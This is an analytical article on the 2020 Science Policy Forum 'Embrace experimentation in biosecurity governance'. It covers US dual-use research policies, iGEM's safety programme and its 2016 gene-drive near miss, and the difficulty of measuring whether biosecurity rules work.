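# "Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance" (Science, 2020) by Sam Weiss Evans and co-authors

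## The article, its authors and the rules it addressed

*Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance* (2020), by Sam Weiss Evans, Jacob Beal and colleagues, is a three-page article about the rules and programmes through which governments, universities and companies try to stop people from misusing biology. It appeared in *Science* on 10 April 2020 as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for short arguments about policy, and contains no new data. Its 18 authors argue that organisations keep introducing new ways to govern biology but rarely evaluate or compare them, so it is hard to know which ones work. They argue that organisations should instead treat each measure as an experiment by stating their assumptions and what they expect it to achieve, checking the result and sharing what they learn.

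### Origin and authorship

Three of the authors worked at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office and one at the Public Health Agency of Canada. Others came from a US Army research centre, the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Joint Genome Institute, a US Department of Energy facility that synthesises DNA for researchers. Most of the rest were at universities.

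The mix goes back to a workshop, "Novel Practices in Biosecurity Governance", which Evans organised at the University of Cambridge in July 2019. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) planned it for about 40 practitioners over a day and a half, and promised participants an invitation to co-author the resulting publication. The organisers started from a gap between strategy and practice. People who carry out a biosecurity policy have to interpret it for an institution that its drafters may not have considered. They also find that some moments in a research project seem to need more or less attention to security than the policy requires. According to CSER, groups of practitioners had been working out their own answers for a decade, with no good way of sharing them.

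Evans, Beal and colleagues credit their three main lessons to this workshop in their submitted manuscript, *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance*. In the published article, they thank the participants but present the lessons as their own. Both versions distil what a selected group of practitioners told one another. The authors' claim that two decades of biosecurity efforts have largely skipped the basic steps of design, reassessment and cooperation rests on "our collective experience", which is useful evidence but not a survey.

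Evans came to the subject through export controls. After a first degree in physics and philosophy, he wrote an Oxford doctorate on how the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, changes its lists of controlled items, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sam Weiss Evans*. His field is science and technology studies, which examines how science and its social and political setting shape each other. *Export Controls and the Tensions Between Academic Freedom and National Security* (2012), which he wrote with Walter Valdivia, traces the long contest between American academics and trade regulators over who has authority over research. He spent 2018–2019 as a visiting fellow at CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, writing a book with the working title *Is This a Threat?*. According to CRASSH's summary, one of the book's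 two main points is that nobody can settle whether something is a security concern apart from its context. Evans already had the later article's argument in outline by September 2018, when he gave a conference talk in Japan, *This is not your "father's" biosecurity* (2018), that presented several programmes as "experiments" in governing security, including one at the FBI and one at iGEM.

iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, is a yearly contest in synthetic biology, and its safety programme is the article's leading example of good practice. Evans and Megan Palmer of Stanford both sat on the committee that oversees that programme, and they declared it. The other declarations are of the same kind. David Gillum was the 2020 president of ABSA International, the biosafety association whose training plans the authors describe. Kavita Berger held a post connected with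 the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort that they recommend as a place to learn, and Mark van Passel had recently left one. Schmidt Futures and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Evans, and the Open Philanthropy Project supported Palmer and Jacob Jordan. These ties are how the authors came to know the programmes in such detail. They also make the favourable account of iGEM an insiders' account, and the paper that the authors cite for it has Evans and Palmer among its own authors.

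### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

Biosafety protects against accidents, such as a technician's infection or a laboratory leak, while biosecurity protects against deliberate acts (theft, diversion or release). Gillum (2025) gives similar US government definitions in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*. Evans and colleagues use a wider term, "biosecurity governance", and note that it has no internationally agreed definition. They take it to cover all the processes that influence behaviour to prevent or deter the misuse of biological science and technology. Their definition therefore includes training courses and research grant conditions as well as physical measures such as freezer locks.

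Scientists do dual-use research for legitimate purposes, but others could use it to cause harm. Much of biology fits this description, so US officials single out dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Rules about storage and transport are not enough to address this concern because it covers knowledge as well as material.

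### The American rules in 2020

The most concrete US controls are the select agent regulations, which cover certain dangerous pathogens and toxins listed by name. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent comes under the oversight of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or the Department of Agriculture. The regulations do not cover unlisted pathogens or weakened strains that officials have formally excluded. They mainly concern custody of the material and have little to do with what a scientist learns from it.

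Export controls also depend on lists, but they apply to transfers abroad. One set of regulations covers military items and another covers dual-use goods, and exporters of controlled items or technical information may need a licence from the State or Commerce Department. The National Academies explain in *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016) that, under the "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. One set of regulations determines the country by latest citizenship or permanent residence, and the other by country of birth and all current citizenships. The controls do not cover exchanges among US citizens within the United States or most research that universities intend to publish openly. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, Evans (2019) estimated that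 agreeing international controls on a worrying technology can take up to four years after it is identified. He advised the department to define such technologies formally only where it could be sure that the United States would be their sole possessor for that long.

Neither system fitted the problem that arose in 2011, when two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 avian influenza so that it spread between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. A dispute followed over whether to publish the work in full. Kraemer and Gostin, in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, argued that open review within institutions would balance scientific freedom and security better than limits on publication, and US policy moved largely in that direction.

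The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) calls for oversight of projects that involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins and can reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. The federal agency funding a project then decides whether it is dual use research of concern and draws up a plan with the institution or researcher to reduce the risk. The plan may change the experiment, add security or set out how to communicate the results. If the plan is not enough, the agency can ask for redactions, classify the research or withdraw funding.

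A companion policy, the *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (DURC) (2014), took effect in September 2015 and made institutions responsible for the first review. The lead scientist reports any work with one of the 15 listed agents. A committee of at least five people decides whether the work could produce one of the seven effects and, if so, whether it is DURC, and the institution tells the funder within 30 days. If the work is DURC, the institution must also submit a draft plan within 90 days of the committee's decision, and the work should not go ahead until the funder has approved the plan. The policy covers only the 15 agents and only institutions that take federal money for life sciences. Officials could only encourage other institutions to set up something similar.

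The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy chose this narrow scope after receiving public comments on whether to widen it. Its *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reported 18 comments on the question, of which 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured a wider one. Eight warned of harm to research. One institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment work for dual-use risks saw no added burden in a wider rule, and one commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any work likely to produce one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because such review was new to many institutions, and promised to consider an expansion later. A single institution's experience proves little, but this one already had experience of wider review, and Evans and colleagues want regulators to seek that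 sort of evidence.

On 17 October 2014, 23 days after releasing the institutional policy, the government paused funding for selected experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The SARS and MERS viruses were not among the policy's 15 agents. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 with *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) because HHS now had a new way to review such work.

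The newer policy, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), applies according to the organism that an experiment is likely to produce. In its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked agencies to give extra review to "enhanced" pathogens, whose transmissibility or virulence someone has increased, making them likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. HHS implemented this guidance in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). Before funding a proposal, the agency refers it to a departmental group with expertise in science, biosafety, security, law and ethics. The group applies eight criteria, including that no safer method would answer the question equally well and that the research is ethically justifiable.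 According to Evans and colleagues, no earlier US policy of this kind had raised the question of ethical justification. If a proposal fails any criterion, the group recommends against funding it, but the funding agency makes the final decision.

Much research falls outside P3CO. Pathogens found in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are, and surveillance and vaccine production are exempt. The policy covers only federally funded work, and the White House guidance did not bind agencies. Referral is also a weak point, because the departmental group reviews only the projects that the funding agency sends it. If the funder does not expect a project to yield an enhanced pathogen, the group never sees it.

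### "Sporadic and often ad hoc"

Evans and colleagues describe the newer measures as "sporadic and often ad hoc responses to particular security deficiencies". The history from DURC to P3CO largely supports this description. A controversy over two experiments led to a list-based policy. The list turned out to miss viruses that officials feared, and another policy with a different trigger was added while the list stayed in force.

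The charge is a little hard on the officials in one respect. They had meant to learn. The 2012 policy had as one of its two stated purposes the collection of information for a later revision, and agencies were to send in regular counts of DURC projects. The 2014 policy included a principle of periodic evaluation, for effectiveness as well as for the burden on research. The White House wanted an assessment of P3CO within a year of its adoption. What failed was the follow-through. In their manuscript Evans and colleagues date the start of the reviews of both policies to about January 2020, roughly a year late in the case of P3CO, and add that people who worked with the DURC policy had been asking for one for years. The planned P3CO assessment was also a limited one. It was to examine the effects on research programmes and institutions, and on work with enhanced pathogens, with no stated measure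 of whether the policy made misuse or an accident less likely. (The government issued a single policy for both kinds of research in May 2024.)

Institutions were increasingly asking biosafety professionals to judge security as well as safety, and many of them did not know how to assess a security concern or think about malicious intent. ABSA already ran two biosafety credentials and began to explore one in biosecurity. According to *Building Capacity for Cyberbiosecurity Training*, the only standardised biosecurity credential at the time was a certificate from the International Federation of Biosafety Associations. In February 2020 Rebecca Moritz, Berger, Gillum and a fourth author made the case for a professional credential in *Science*. According to the summary in Pandora Report's *Promoting Biosecurity by Professionalizing Biosecurity* (2020), they argued that policies built around pathogens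 and toxins may not deal adequately with newer technologies, and that the field needs a workforce with a common set of skills.

More training may well improve security, but whether certified staff catch more problems than uncertified staff is an open question, and Evans and colleagues offer no evidence on it. They wrote in the manuscript that ABSA's members "assumed" more training would improve security, but in the published article they wrote that ABSA "concluded" it would. Moritz, Berger and Gillum co-wrote both *Science* articles, so the group that called for testing assumptions also held one that needed testing.

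### What COVID-19 added

Evans gave his talk in 2018 and the workshop met in 2019, both before the pandemic. The authors finished the manuscript after COVID-19 had been named and mentioned it in one clause, as a natural development that was testing existing governance. The published text keeps that remark and adds a call for "thinking beyond the current crisis".

The virus featured much more prominently in the publicity than in the article. Harvard Kennedy School, where Evans was a fellow, opened its announcement with the pandemic and quoted him as saying that it should not take "hundreds of thousands of corpses" and a recession to make societies examine how they govern health security and biosecurity. Six days after publication, Axios ran *Coronavirus spawns a new model for biosecurity* (2020), a headline that wrongly implies the virus came before the model.

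COVID-19 gave the authors an audience and a vivid example of the harm of being unprepared. It is weaker evidence for their particular claim, because they treated the disease as natural in origin and their definition of biosecurity governance concerns misuse. A natural outbreak tests hospitals, disease surveillance and public health agencies, but it reveals very little about whether a university committee with a list of 15 agents would notice a dangerous project.

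## The argument that governance rests on untested assumptions

Nobody knows how often such a committee would notice a dangerous project, and the article's argument starts from gaps of this kind. Evans and colleagues do not set it out step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every rule presupposes something about how science works, what the threats are and who should be in charge.
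2. Organisations rarely evaluate these assumptions, and nothing guarantees that the original ones were the best available.
3. A wrong assumption could lead to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic from a laboratory-made pathogen, so organisations need signs of failure that come earlier.
4. Rules change anyway as technology and society change, and each change is a chance to learn.

Evans and co-authors conclude that organisations should state their rules as hypotheses, measure whether they hold and compare results with one another. A hypothesis for the DURC policies might read: "After a day's training, a university committee will flag at least nine in ten of the proposals that an outside panel finds worrying." (The wording and figure are illustrative.) A committee could fail that test, but little short of an attack would count against a general promise to reduce risk.

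### Packages of assumptions

According to Evans and colleagues, the assumptions behind a rule "tend to come in packages". Export controls, for example, work only if science comes in separate items, such as a published article or a specimen, so that stopping the item stops the capability from spreading. They also work only if the threat is likely to come from abroad and not from a colleague in the same laboratory. These assumptions support each other, because checking at the border makes sense only if knowledge travels in separate items and the danger is abroad. Even the "deemed export" rules, which apply inside American laboratories, sort people by nationality.

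In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) gives reasons to doubt that knowledge comes in separate items. Findings build on earlier findings, so reviewers struggle to say how much danger a single paper adds. Reproducing an experiment also takes practical skill that a written account does not convey. He suggests that funders, who already choose which lines of research to support, assess each line as a whole instead of waiting for one alarming manuscript.

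The DURC policies assume that scientists are best placed to govern themselves. The lead scientist decides whether to report a project, yet may have no training in recognising a security risk. Rappert, whom Evans and colleagues cite on this point, collected figures on how rarely anyone raises a concern. After adopting security guidelines in 2003, the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 for extra review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason.

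These counts may be low because very little research is worrying, or because the people looking do not know what to look for. A count of flagged papers therefore cannot settle whether scientists recognise the risks. Rappert cites many studies in which few practising scientists were aware that others could misuse their work. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, however, nearly one in six said they had changed their own research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those asked completed that survey, so the true share could be quite different. The journal figures are also older than the DURC policies and do not measure how university committees perform.

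Evans and colleagues were blunter about DURC in their submitted manuscript, where they wrote that evidence against scientists' self-governance is hard to get into the redesign of policy. In the published version they wrote instead that the evidence is hard to gather, and conceded that scientists may know how to reduce a risk once someone has identified it. They also cut a passage arguing that updating the DURC policies could not fix their poor implementation, lack of global reach or the limits of their list. They had attributed these problems partly to the idea that oversight of basic research should stay very light, to "minimize the burden placed on science".

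"Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance" overstated the point about the list, because a revision can change a list or drop it, and the P3CO policy had already used a different trigger. The remark about burden deserved to stay. It concerns a value judgement as well as a fact. An experiment could measure how much delay a review causes and how many more problems it catches, but somebody would still have to decide whether catching those problems justifies the delay.

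Anyone who regulates by list assumes that the dangers are already known. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the 2012 and 2014 policies would both have covered the H5N1 experiments had they been in force. Officials drew up the policies after the dispute over those experiments, so it is unsurprising that they cover them, and their list still missed SARS and MERS. Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* reports that in 2022 David Relman, Megan Palmer and others recommended extending the DURC framework to all human pathogens. This would remove the assumption that the dangers are already known but rely more on the assumption that scientists can judge their own projects, because many more of them would have to do so without a listed name to prompt them.

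### What the authors mean by an experiment

Evans and colleagues use "experiment" to mean a deliberate social experiment, in which people introduce something new under uncertainty and with limited control, and try to learn from it systematically. They take the idea from van de Poel, Mehos and Asveld's (2017) introduction to a book on experiments with technology. In biosecurity, nobody can foresee all the effects of a rule, and control is limited because many people interpret the rule and carry it out. Learning is systematic if someone records what happens and uses the record to revise the rule.

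In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes deliberate experiments from de facto ones. He argues that any new technology is a de facto experiment, because surprises are likely however carefully people prepare. The experiment becomes deliberate when people introduce the technology in steps, monitor its effects and stand ready to change or stop it. Van de Poel is writing about technologies. The manuscript of the *Science* article also mentioned only "new technology", and the published version adds "and policy". Van de Poel notes that the philosopher John Dewey was already calling policy measures a kind of experiment in 1938.

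A governance experiment in this sense can begin at full scale and has no fixed end. It therefore differs from a pilot, which is a small trial before a decision on full adoption, although it can include one. It also differs from a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or institutions to receive a measure or go without it, so that they can attribute later differences to the measure. American researchers tested income support this way, as far as they could, between 1968 and 1982. A federal biosecurity rule usually applies to every funded institution at once, which leaves no comparison group.

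The experimentation that Evans and colleagues propose most closely resembles adaptive management, in which managers adjust a measure as results come in. Van de Poel also treats the two ideas as related. They differ mostly in scope. Managers usually adjust the details of a rule, for example by adding an agent to a list. Evans and colleagues also want organisations to question what counts as a security concern and who should handle it, and to share what they learn with organisations that have answered these questions differently.

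Evans and colleagues borrow the idea of social experiments from van de Poel, but he describes learning from them as trial and error, which he explicitly contrasts with testing hypotheses. Evans and colleagues ask for hypotheses, with measures chosen at the start. Their version is stricter, and better where it is possible, because people who choose the measure afterwards can call almost any result a success. But failures are hard to interpret when several assumptions are tested together. If a committee flags no projects for five years, its training or its list might be at fault, or there might have been nothing to flag. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, nobody has formally tested the general approach of treating new technologies as continuing social experiments, at least not through an institution.

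### Earlier versions in biosecurity

A decade before the *Science* article, *Adaptive Approaches to Biosecurity Governance* (Cook, Liu and colleagues, 2010) proposed viewing governance as a "multidisciplinary, interactive experiment acknowledging uncertainty". The paper dealt with Australia's defences against invasive species, which Australians also call biosecurity. Cook, Liu and colleagues wanted information sharing between organisations, aligned incentives, policy experiments and several overlapping centres of decision-making. Their paper contains much of what Evans and colleagues later proposed, though the *Science* article does not cite it. Pests are an easier subject, however, because they arrive often enough for officials to count them, unlike deliberate biological attacks.

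A closer forerunner is *A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk* (2015), by Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman at Stanford. It called for new leadership and a sober look at the legacy of Asilomar, the 1970s conference at which scientists wrote their own guidelines for recombinant DNA. Relman called American oversight "piecemeal, ad hoc, and uncoordinated", according to Lab Manager, and Palmer complained that there was too little public information to assess benefits and risks. Palmer later co-wrote the 2020 article, which cites the 2015 paper and makes nearly the same diagnosis. The 2015 paper proposed that a senior official, perhaps a special assistant to the president, coordinate the management of risk, whereas the 2020 article proposed that many organisations try different things and share the results. A central office could make results easier to compare, but it might also reduce the number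 of approaches tried.

### How far the assumptions are untested

The claim that organisations rarely evaluate their assumptions is open to objection, because one of the article's authors, Kavita Berger, had led an evaluation. She and three colleagues wrote a roadmap for US biosecurity and biodefence policy, which the manuscript dates to 2017. DiEuliis (2018), one of the roadmap's authors, announced its release in June 2018 in *Roadmap for Implementing Biosecurity and Biodefense Policy in the United States* and wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated existing policy "until now". Pandora Report's *Roadmap for Biosecurity and Biodefense Policy in the United States (2018)* (2024) describes it as the first systems-based analysis of the whole US policy landscape, covering how policies affected one another as of 2017.

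The analysts divided policies into two groups, those meant to prevent theft and misuse and those meant to build defences such as detection and response. In the journal version, *Biodefense Policy Analysis* (2019), DiEuliis, Rao and colleagues reported that policies within a group may reinforce one another but policies in different groups may counteract each other. They also found that most policies focus on pathogens and toxins and do little to address fast-changing biotechnologies.

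The roadmap is a real evaluation, so the premise needs narrower wording. Evans and colleagues cite the journal version, but only to support a remark that organisations know the limits of their assumptions. By 2018 someone had examined how American policies fit together, but a map of policies cannot show whether scientists recognise risks or whether committees catch dangerous projects. If the roadmap was the first of its kind, more than 15 years after the anthrax letters of 2001, it supports the complaint about neglect more than it weakens it.

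Other sources support this argument. Weighing the risks of a DURC project against its benefits is probably the hardest part of the policy, but Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, found that the process had received little attention. Even biosafety has little evidence behind it, though accidents supply more data than attacks do. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* summarises a paper in which Rocco Casagrande argues for research into how laboratory accidents happen and whether training and equipment prevent them. He thinks $10 million a year would pay for important work.

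In the spring of 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues directly asked American biosafety and biosecurity professionals whether the DURC and P3CO policies reduce risk (*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, 2024). Respondents gave the DURC policy an average of 2.80 out of 5 and the P3CO rules on enhanced pathogens 2.65. These scores are the opinions of people who help to run the system. Those who trusted their own institution's channels for reporting violations also rated the policies higher, which the researchers acknowledge may only reflect a hopeful temperament.

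The survey also bears on the idea that every rule change is a chance to learn. About half of the academic respondents who answered the question (93 of 180) said that their workplace reviewed experiments beyond those the DURC policy covered. Researchers could have compared what wider and narrower reviews caught at any time since 2015, without changing any rules. But the survey closed in April 2024, and the government replaced both policies in May. Rules do keep changing, as the premise says, but people learn little from a change unless someone has measured conditions beforehand, and a new rule may replace the old one before the old one has produced useful results.

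The authors are right that there is no prior reason to think the original assumptions are the best, but this is a modest claim. A rule can fall short of the best and still be good enough, and the money for testing it might do more good elsewhere. The possibility of catastrophe makes the case for testing strong, provided that testing can give a warning in time.

### Measuring prevention when attacks are rare

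Attacks and releases are so rare that counting them, the obvious way to measure a security rule, is almost useless. In a hypothetical example, 700 projects might each run under a rule for five years, or 3,500 project-years in total, without an incident. If each project has the same chance *p* of an incident in any year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3,500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,500, or 1 in 1,170. This is the statistical rule of three: after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A yearly limit of 1 in 1,170 for every project is too high to be reassuring when an incident might kill millions of people.

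The clean record is also very weak evidence on whether the rule helped. Suppose the true yearly rate per project is 1 in 10,000 without the rule and 1 in 20,000 with it. The chance of no events in 3,500 project-years is about 70% without the rule and 84% with it, so a clean record is likely either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting that halving of the risk, researchers would need roughly 470,000 project-years with the rule and as many without it.

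Test cases give an answer much sooner. Suppose someone feeds a screening system 100 mock proposals that experts consider worrying, and the system flags 80. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 71 to 87%. If the system flagged 320 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 76 to 84%. A rival that caught 95 of the original 100 would clearly be better at the task, and its owners could find that out in days. The argument is for collecting this sort of early signal, and the owners of the weaker system could use the 20 missed cases to decide where to start repairs.

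A screening system that fails an easy test certainly has a problem, but passing shows only that it can handle cases like those in the test. Experts write test cases about dangers they have already imagined, so the test has the same weakness as a list. A person with bad intentions might also disguise a project or never submit it. Asking outsiders to write new and deliberately disguised cases would help, but it would not solve these problems entirely. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If ten projects in 10,000 are worrying, a system that catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 500 harmless projects along with those eight. And the experts may not agree on the right answers. Rappert records that when the US government's biosecurity advisory board reconsidered the H5N1 papers, it split 12 to 6 over publishing one of them.

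### Catastrophic failure and consent

Trial and error suits problems where errors do little harm. A rule on dangerous pathogens seems a bad candidate, since an error might cause an epidemic. Evans and colleagues concede that their experiment metaphor has limits here, because security strategies "are designed not to fail catastrophically", but their only answer is that they mean a social experiment, not a laboratory one. That doesn't address the worry, because a pandemic would be just as hard to reverse.

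A better answer to the objection is that the risk depends on what the experiment changes. Sending mock proposals to a committee removes no protection, and neither does comparing universities that already review different amounts of research. A regulator can also run a new screening method alongside the old one until the new one is shown to work. Van de Poel's framework supports this approach. Several of his 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment concern harm, requiring people to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up gradually and be able to stop. The objection still applies fully to loosening a control just to see what happens, especially when the result is a publication that nobody can take back. It is less convincing as a defence of existing rules, because they may be failing unnoticed.

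People who might suffer from a failed experiment have not agreed to take part, and Evans and colleagues do not discuss consent. Van de Poel rejects individual informed consent for new technologies because nobody can identify everyone a technology may affect, requiring unanimous consent would let any one person veto benefits to everyone else, and the facts a person would need may not be known yet. He asks instead that people be informed, that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw. He also asks for protection for the vulnerable, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. He treats all of these as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist.

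Researchers under a biosecurity rule could have most of these protections. They can comment on a draft, and a university can opt out of the DURC policies by giving up federal funding for life sciences. The wider public cannot withdraw from the risk of a pandemic, so democratic approval has to be its main protection. The objection is strong when an experiment relaxes a safeguard but weak when it only adds scrutiny, because that exposes the public to no new danger. A government that relaxes a safeguard can at least claim an electoral mandate, while a private body that changes its own screening rules cannot.

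## The article's cases and proposals

The iGEM Foundation, a private body, revises its safety rules every year. Evans and colleagues present the foundation's safety and security programme as an existing example of governance by experiment. They describe the FBI's outreach to biologists as a missed opportunity, because the bureau tried something new without first deciding how to tell whether it worked.

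### How iGEM checks projects and revises its rules

When the article appeared, about 6,000 students and community-laboratory members from more than 40 countries took part in iGEM each year. The contest had grown from five teams in 2004 to 353 in 2019, according to Bao in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. From May to November, each team builds a biological system from standard genetic parts and must keep whatever it makes inside the laboratory.

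*The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an insiders' account of the programme, explains how iGEM checks this work. One outside firm uses software to screen the genetic parts for hazards. Another arranges for certified biorisk professionals to read every team's safety plans, first when most teams are moving into the laboratory and again when most have finished there. Hard cases go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteers include specialists and current and former regulators. A team that breaks the rules can lose its place in the contest.

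Evans and colleagues consider these checks an experiment because of the yearly cycle around them. iGEM sets out how it expects each proposed rule change to affect the teams and their oversight, runs the competition, and then reviews the cases that strained the system or got past it. The reviews showed that screening teams' DNA for sequences from known pathogens raised false alarms and missed work that had security implications but involved no known pathogen. The false alarms arose because related species share many genes, and the most widely shared ones tend to do routine jobs such as copying the genome, so a match with a pathogen may be little evidence of danger. iGEM therefore moved to screening sequences by their function instead of the species they came from.

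A list of pathogens can miss some risks, as a German student team's project from 2018 shows. The team planned to engineer bacteria to recover metals from electronic waste, then realised that someone could use such bacteria to damage working electronics. The danger was slight, but they switched to recovering metals from mine water. They spotted the problem more through their own awareness, helped by earlier dual-use work at their university, than through any screening method.

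Screening by function still requires someone to list the functions of concern and decide how confident a prediction must be before it counts. Evans and colleagues explain iGEM's reasoning but give no figures for false alarms or missed projects before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much the screening improved. Commercial DNA suppliers have been slower to change. Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, still describe comparison with known sequences as the prevailing method and argue for adding function-based models, starting with toxins. A newer reason they give for the change is that AI design tools may produce harmful proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. Jacob Beal, the second author of the *Science* article, also co-wrote *Beyond Sequence Similarity*.

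### The gene-drive project of 2016

In sexual reproduction, an offspring normally has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a particular copy of a gene from a parent. A gene drive is engineered DNA that raises those odds, so a trait can spread through a whole population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a drive that escaped could alter wild populations in several countries.

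In 2016 students at the University of Minnesota set out to build a gene drive in yeast and a second drive to reverse its effects. In *iGEM and Gene Drives*, Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022) call the case a near miss. iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives in 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy, but the students presented their project within 11 months of a key demonstration in yeast. They had taken precautions against escape, and they never finished the drive. In *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive*, Swetlitz (2016) reported that the students had joined two of the three pieces of the reversal drive and none of the gene drive itself. Kevin Esvelt, a gene-drive researcher at MIT, told him the project was not dangerous.

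The project used no pathogen, export-controlled item or invasive species, any of which would have prompted closer scrutiny. A certified professional read the team's safety form without flagging it. iGEM also relied on the university's biosafety office, which had no reporting requirement for gene drives and did not know about the project. All of these checks were for familiar dangers, so another of the same kind would probably not have helped.

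Accounts differ on what iGEM knew. Millett and colleagues write that it did not realise the team was working on a gene drive until the students arrived for the final event. But Kenneth Oye, who co-chaired the safety committee and is one of their co-authors, told Swetlitz in 2016 that officials knew beforehand from the team's project website and saw no immediate danger. Oye also remembered the 2015 discussion as exploratory, while Esvelt, who was there, remembered an agreement to keep gene drives out of iGEM. Either the screening failed to alert officials to the project, or they knew about it and iGEM lacked a rule or had not told the students about one. Other organisations would draw different lessons from these two failures, so it is worth writing up a near miss while memories are fresh.

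Committee members drafted a policy at the final event in October 2016, gene-drive researchers reviewed it, and iGEM published it in February 2017. It bars gene drives unless the committee grants an exception. In the version on its 2018 website, iGEM (2018) requires a team to show that the project is safe, follow published laboratory safeguards and join a call with outside experts. iGEM also does not accept working gene drives into its library of parts.

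Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 declared gene-drive projects, but the committee found that none of the six projects qualified. The definition of a gene drive focused on function so that it would not go out of date, but it evidently confused people. The committee clarified it in November 2018, and by the time of the 2022 paper no team had declared a gene drive under the new wording. That may mean the definition improved. Millett and colleagues add that the demanding approval process may have deterred teams, and they acknowledge that many teams do not know or do not follow the rules. Asking teams which ideas they had dropped, and why, would help distinguish these explanations.

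The 2022 paper draws six lessons, addressed mainly to the US government:

1. Gene drives deserve special attention because they could have very wide effects, and nobody is sure how to assess risks that cross borders and generations.
2. Rules should adapt as the technology changes.
3. Review by individual experts cannot keep up with demand and may leave out other kinds of expertise, so regulators need additional methods.
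4. Existing laboratory reviews may miss gene drives in practice even where the rules cover them in theory.
5. Risk management should include discussion of values and the wider effects of research.
6. Governments need to scan regularly for new technologies that could cause trouble.

The fourth lesson follows directly from what happened in Minnesota. The fifth reflects iGEM's beliefs more than those events, since the students had already thought about ethics and the committee still wanted to question them closely. The case also only partly supports scanning for new technologies. iGEM had identified gene drives a year earlier, which helped it write a policy quickly, but it still did not have one in time.

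### How far a student competition can stand for other laboratories

Millett (2018), in *Governing emerging biotechnology*, describes iGEM as a "microcosm" of the field's governance problems and a "test-bed" for new practices. This description has some merit. Evans noted in his 2018 talk that the programme has to deal with more than 40 national and 300 institutional policies, or the lack of them. Teams also adopt new techniques early, and because the competition runs every year, iGEM can change a rule far sooner than a government could.

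But iGEM has powers that few regulators have. It rewards responsible work with medals and prizes, and it requires each team to describe its project and results on a website. It also bans genetic parts taken from the highest-risk group of organisms. Students have much less reason to hide their work than a state laboratory, which may study those organisms in secret, or a company, which may have invested millions in a project that a reviewer wants to stop.

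iGEM's failures therefore carry over to other settings better than its successes do. If trained reviewers missed a project that students were willing to describe openly, reviewers of secret or commercial work could easily miss one too. The fact that students accept a rule in a contest with medals says much less about whether a company would accept it. Even within iGEM, awareness was patchy. The German team surveyed 249 people from 63 teams in 2018 and found that 71% did not know the definition of dual-use research of concern, while 60% knew nobody to contact with a question. The survey may not represent all participants, but it is a poor result for a programme that other organisations are meant to copy.

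Like the earlier evaluation that Evans and colleagues cite, the 2022 paper is largely the work of insiders. At least five of its six authors had worked for iGEM or served on its safety committee. Gillum, by his own account on ABSA International's website, had judged the contest and served on the committee since 2015. The *Science* article's declarations don't mention that role, though he may have left it by then. These insiders described their own failure in detail, but they also chose which cases to describe. Outsiders could test the programme more convincingly by submitting mock projects and publishing the results.

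### The FBI's outreach as a missed experiment

Around 2010 the FBI's Biological Countermeasures Unit decided it needed to keep up with biology and work closely with universities, companies and the community laboratories where amateurs practise DIY biology. It built up its own scientific expertise and asked scientists to take responsibility for spotting security concerns. Evans and colleagues name the agent in charge, Edward You, and quote his pitch from a 2010 talk: "and we're here to help. Really. And we need you!"

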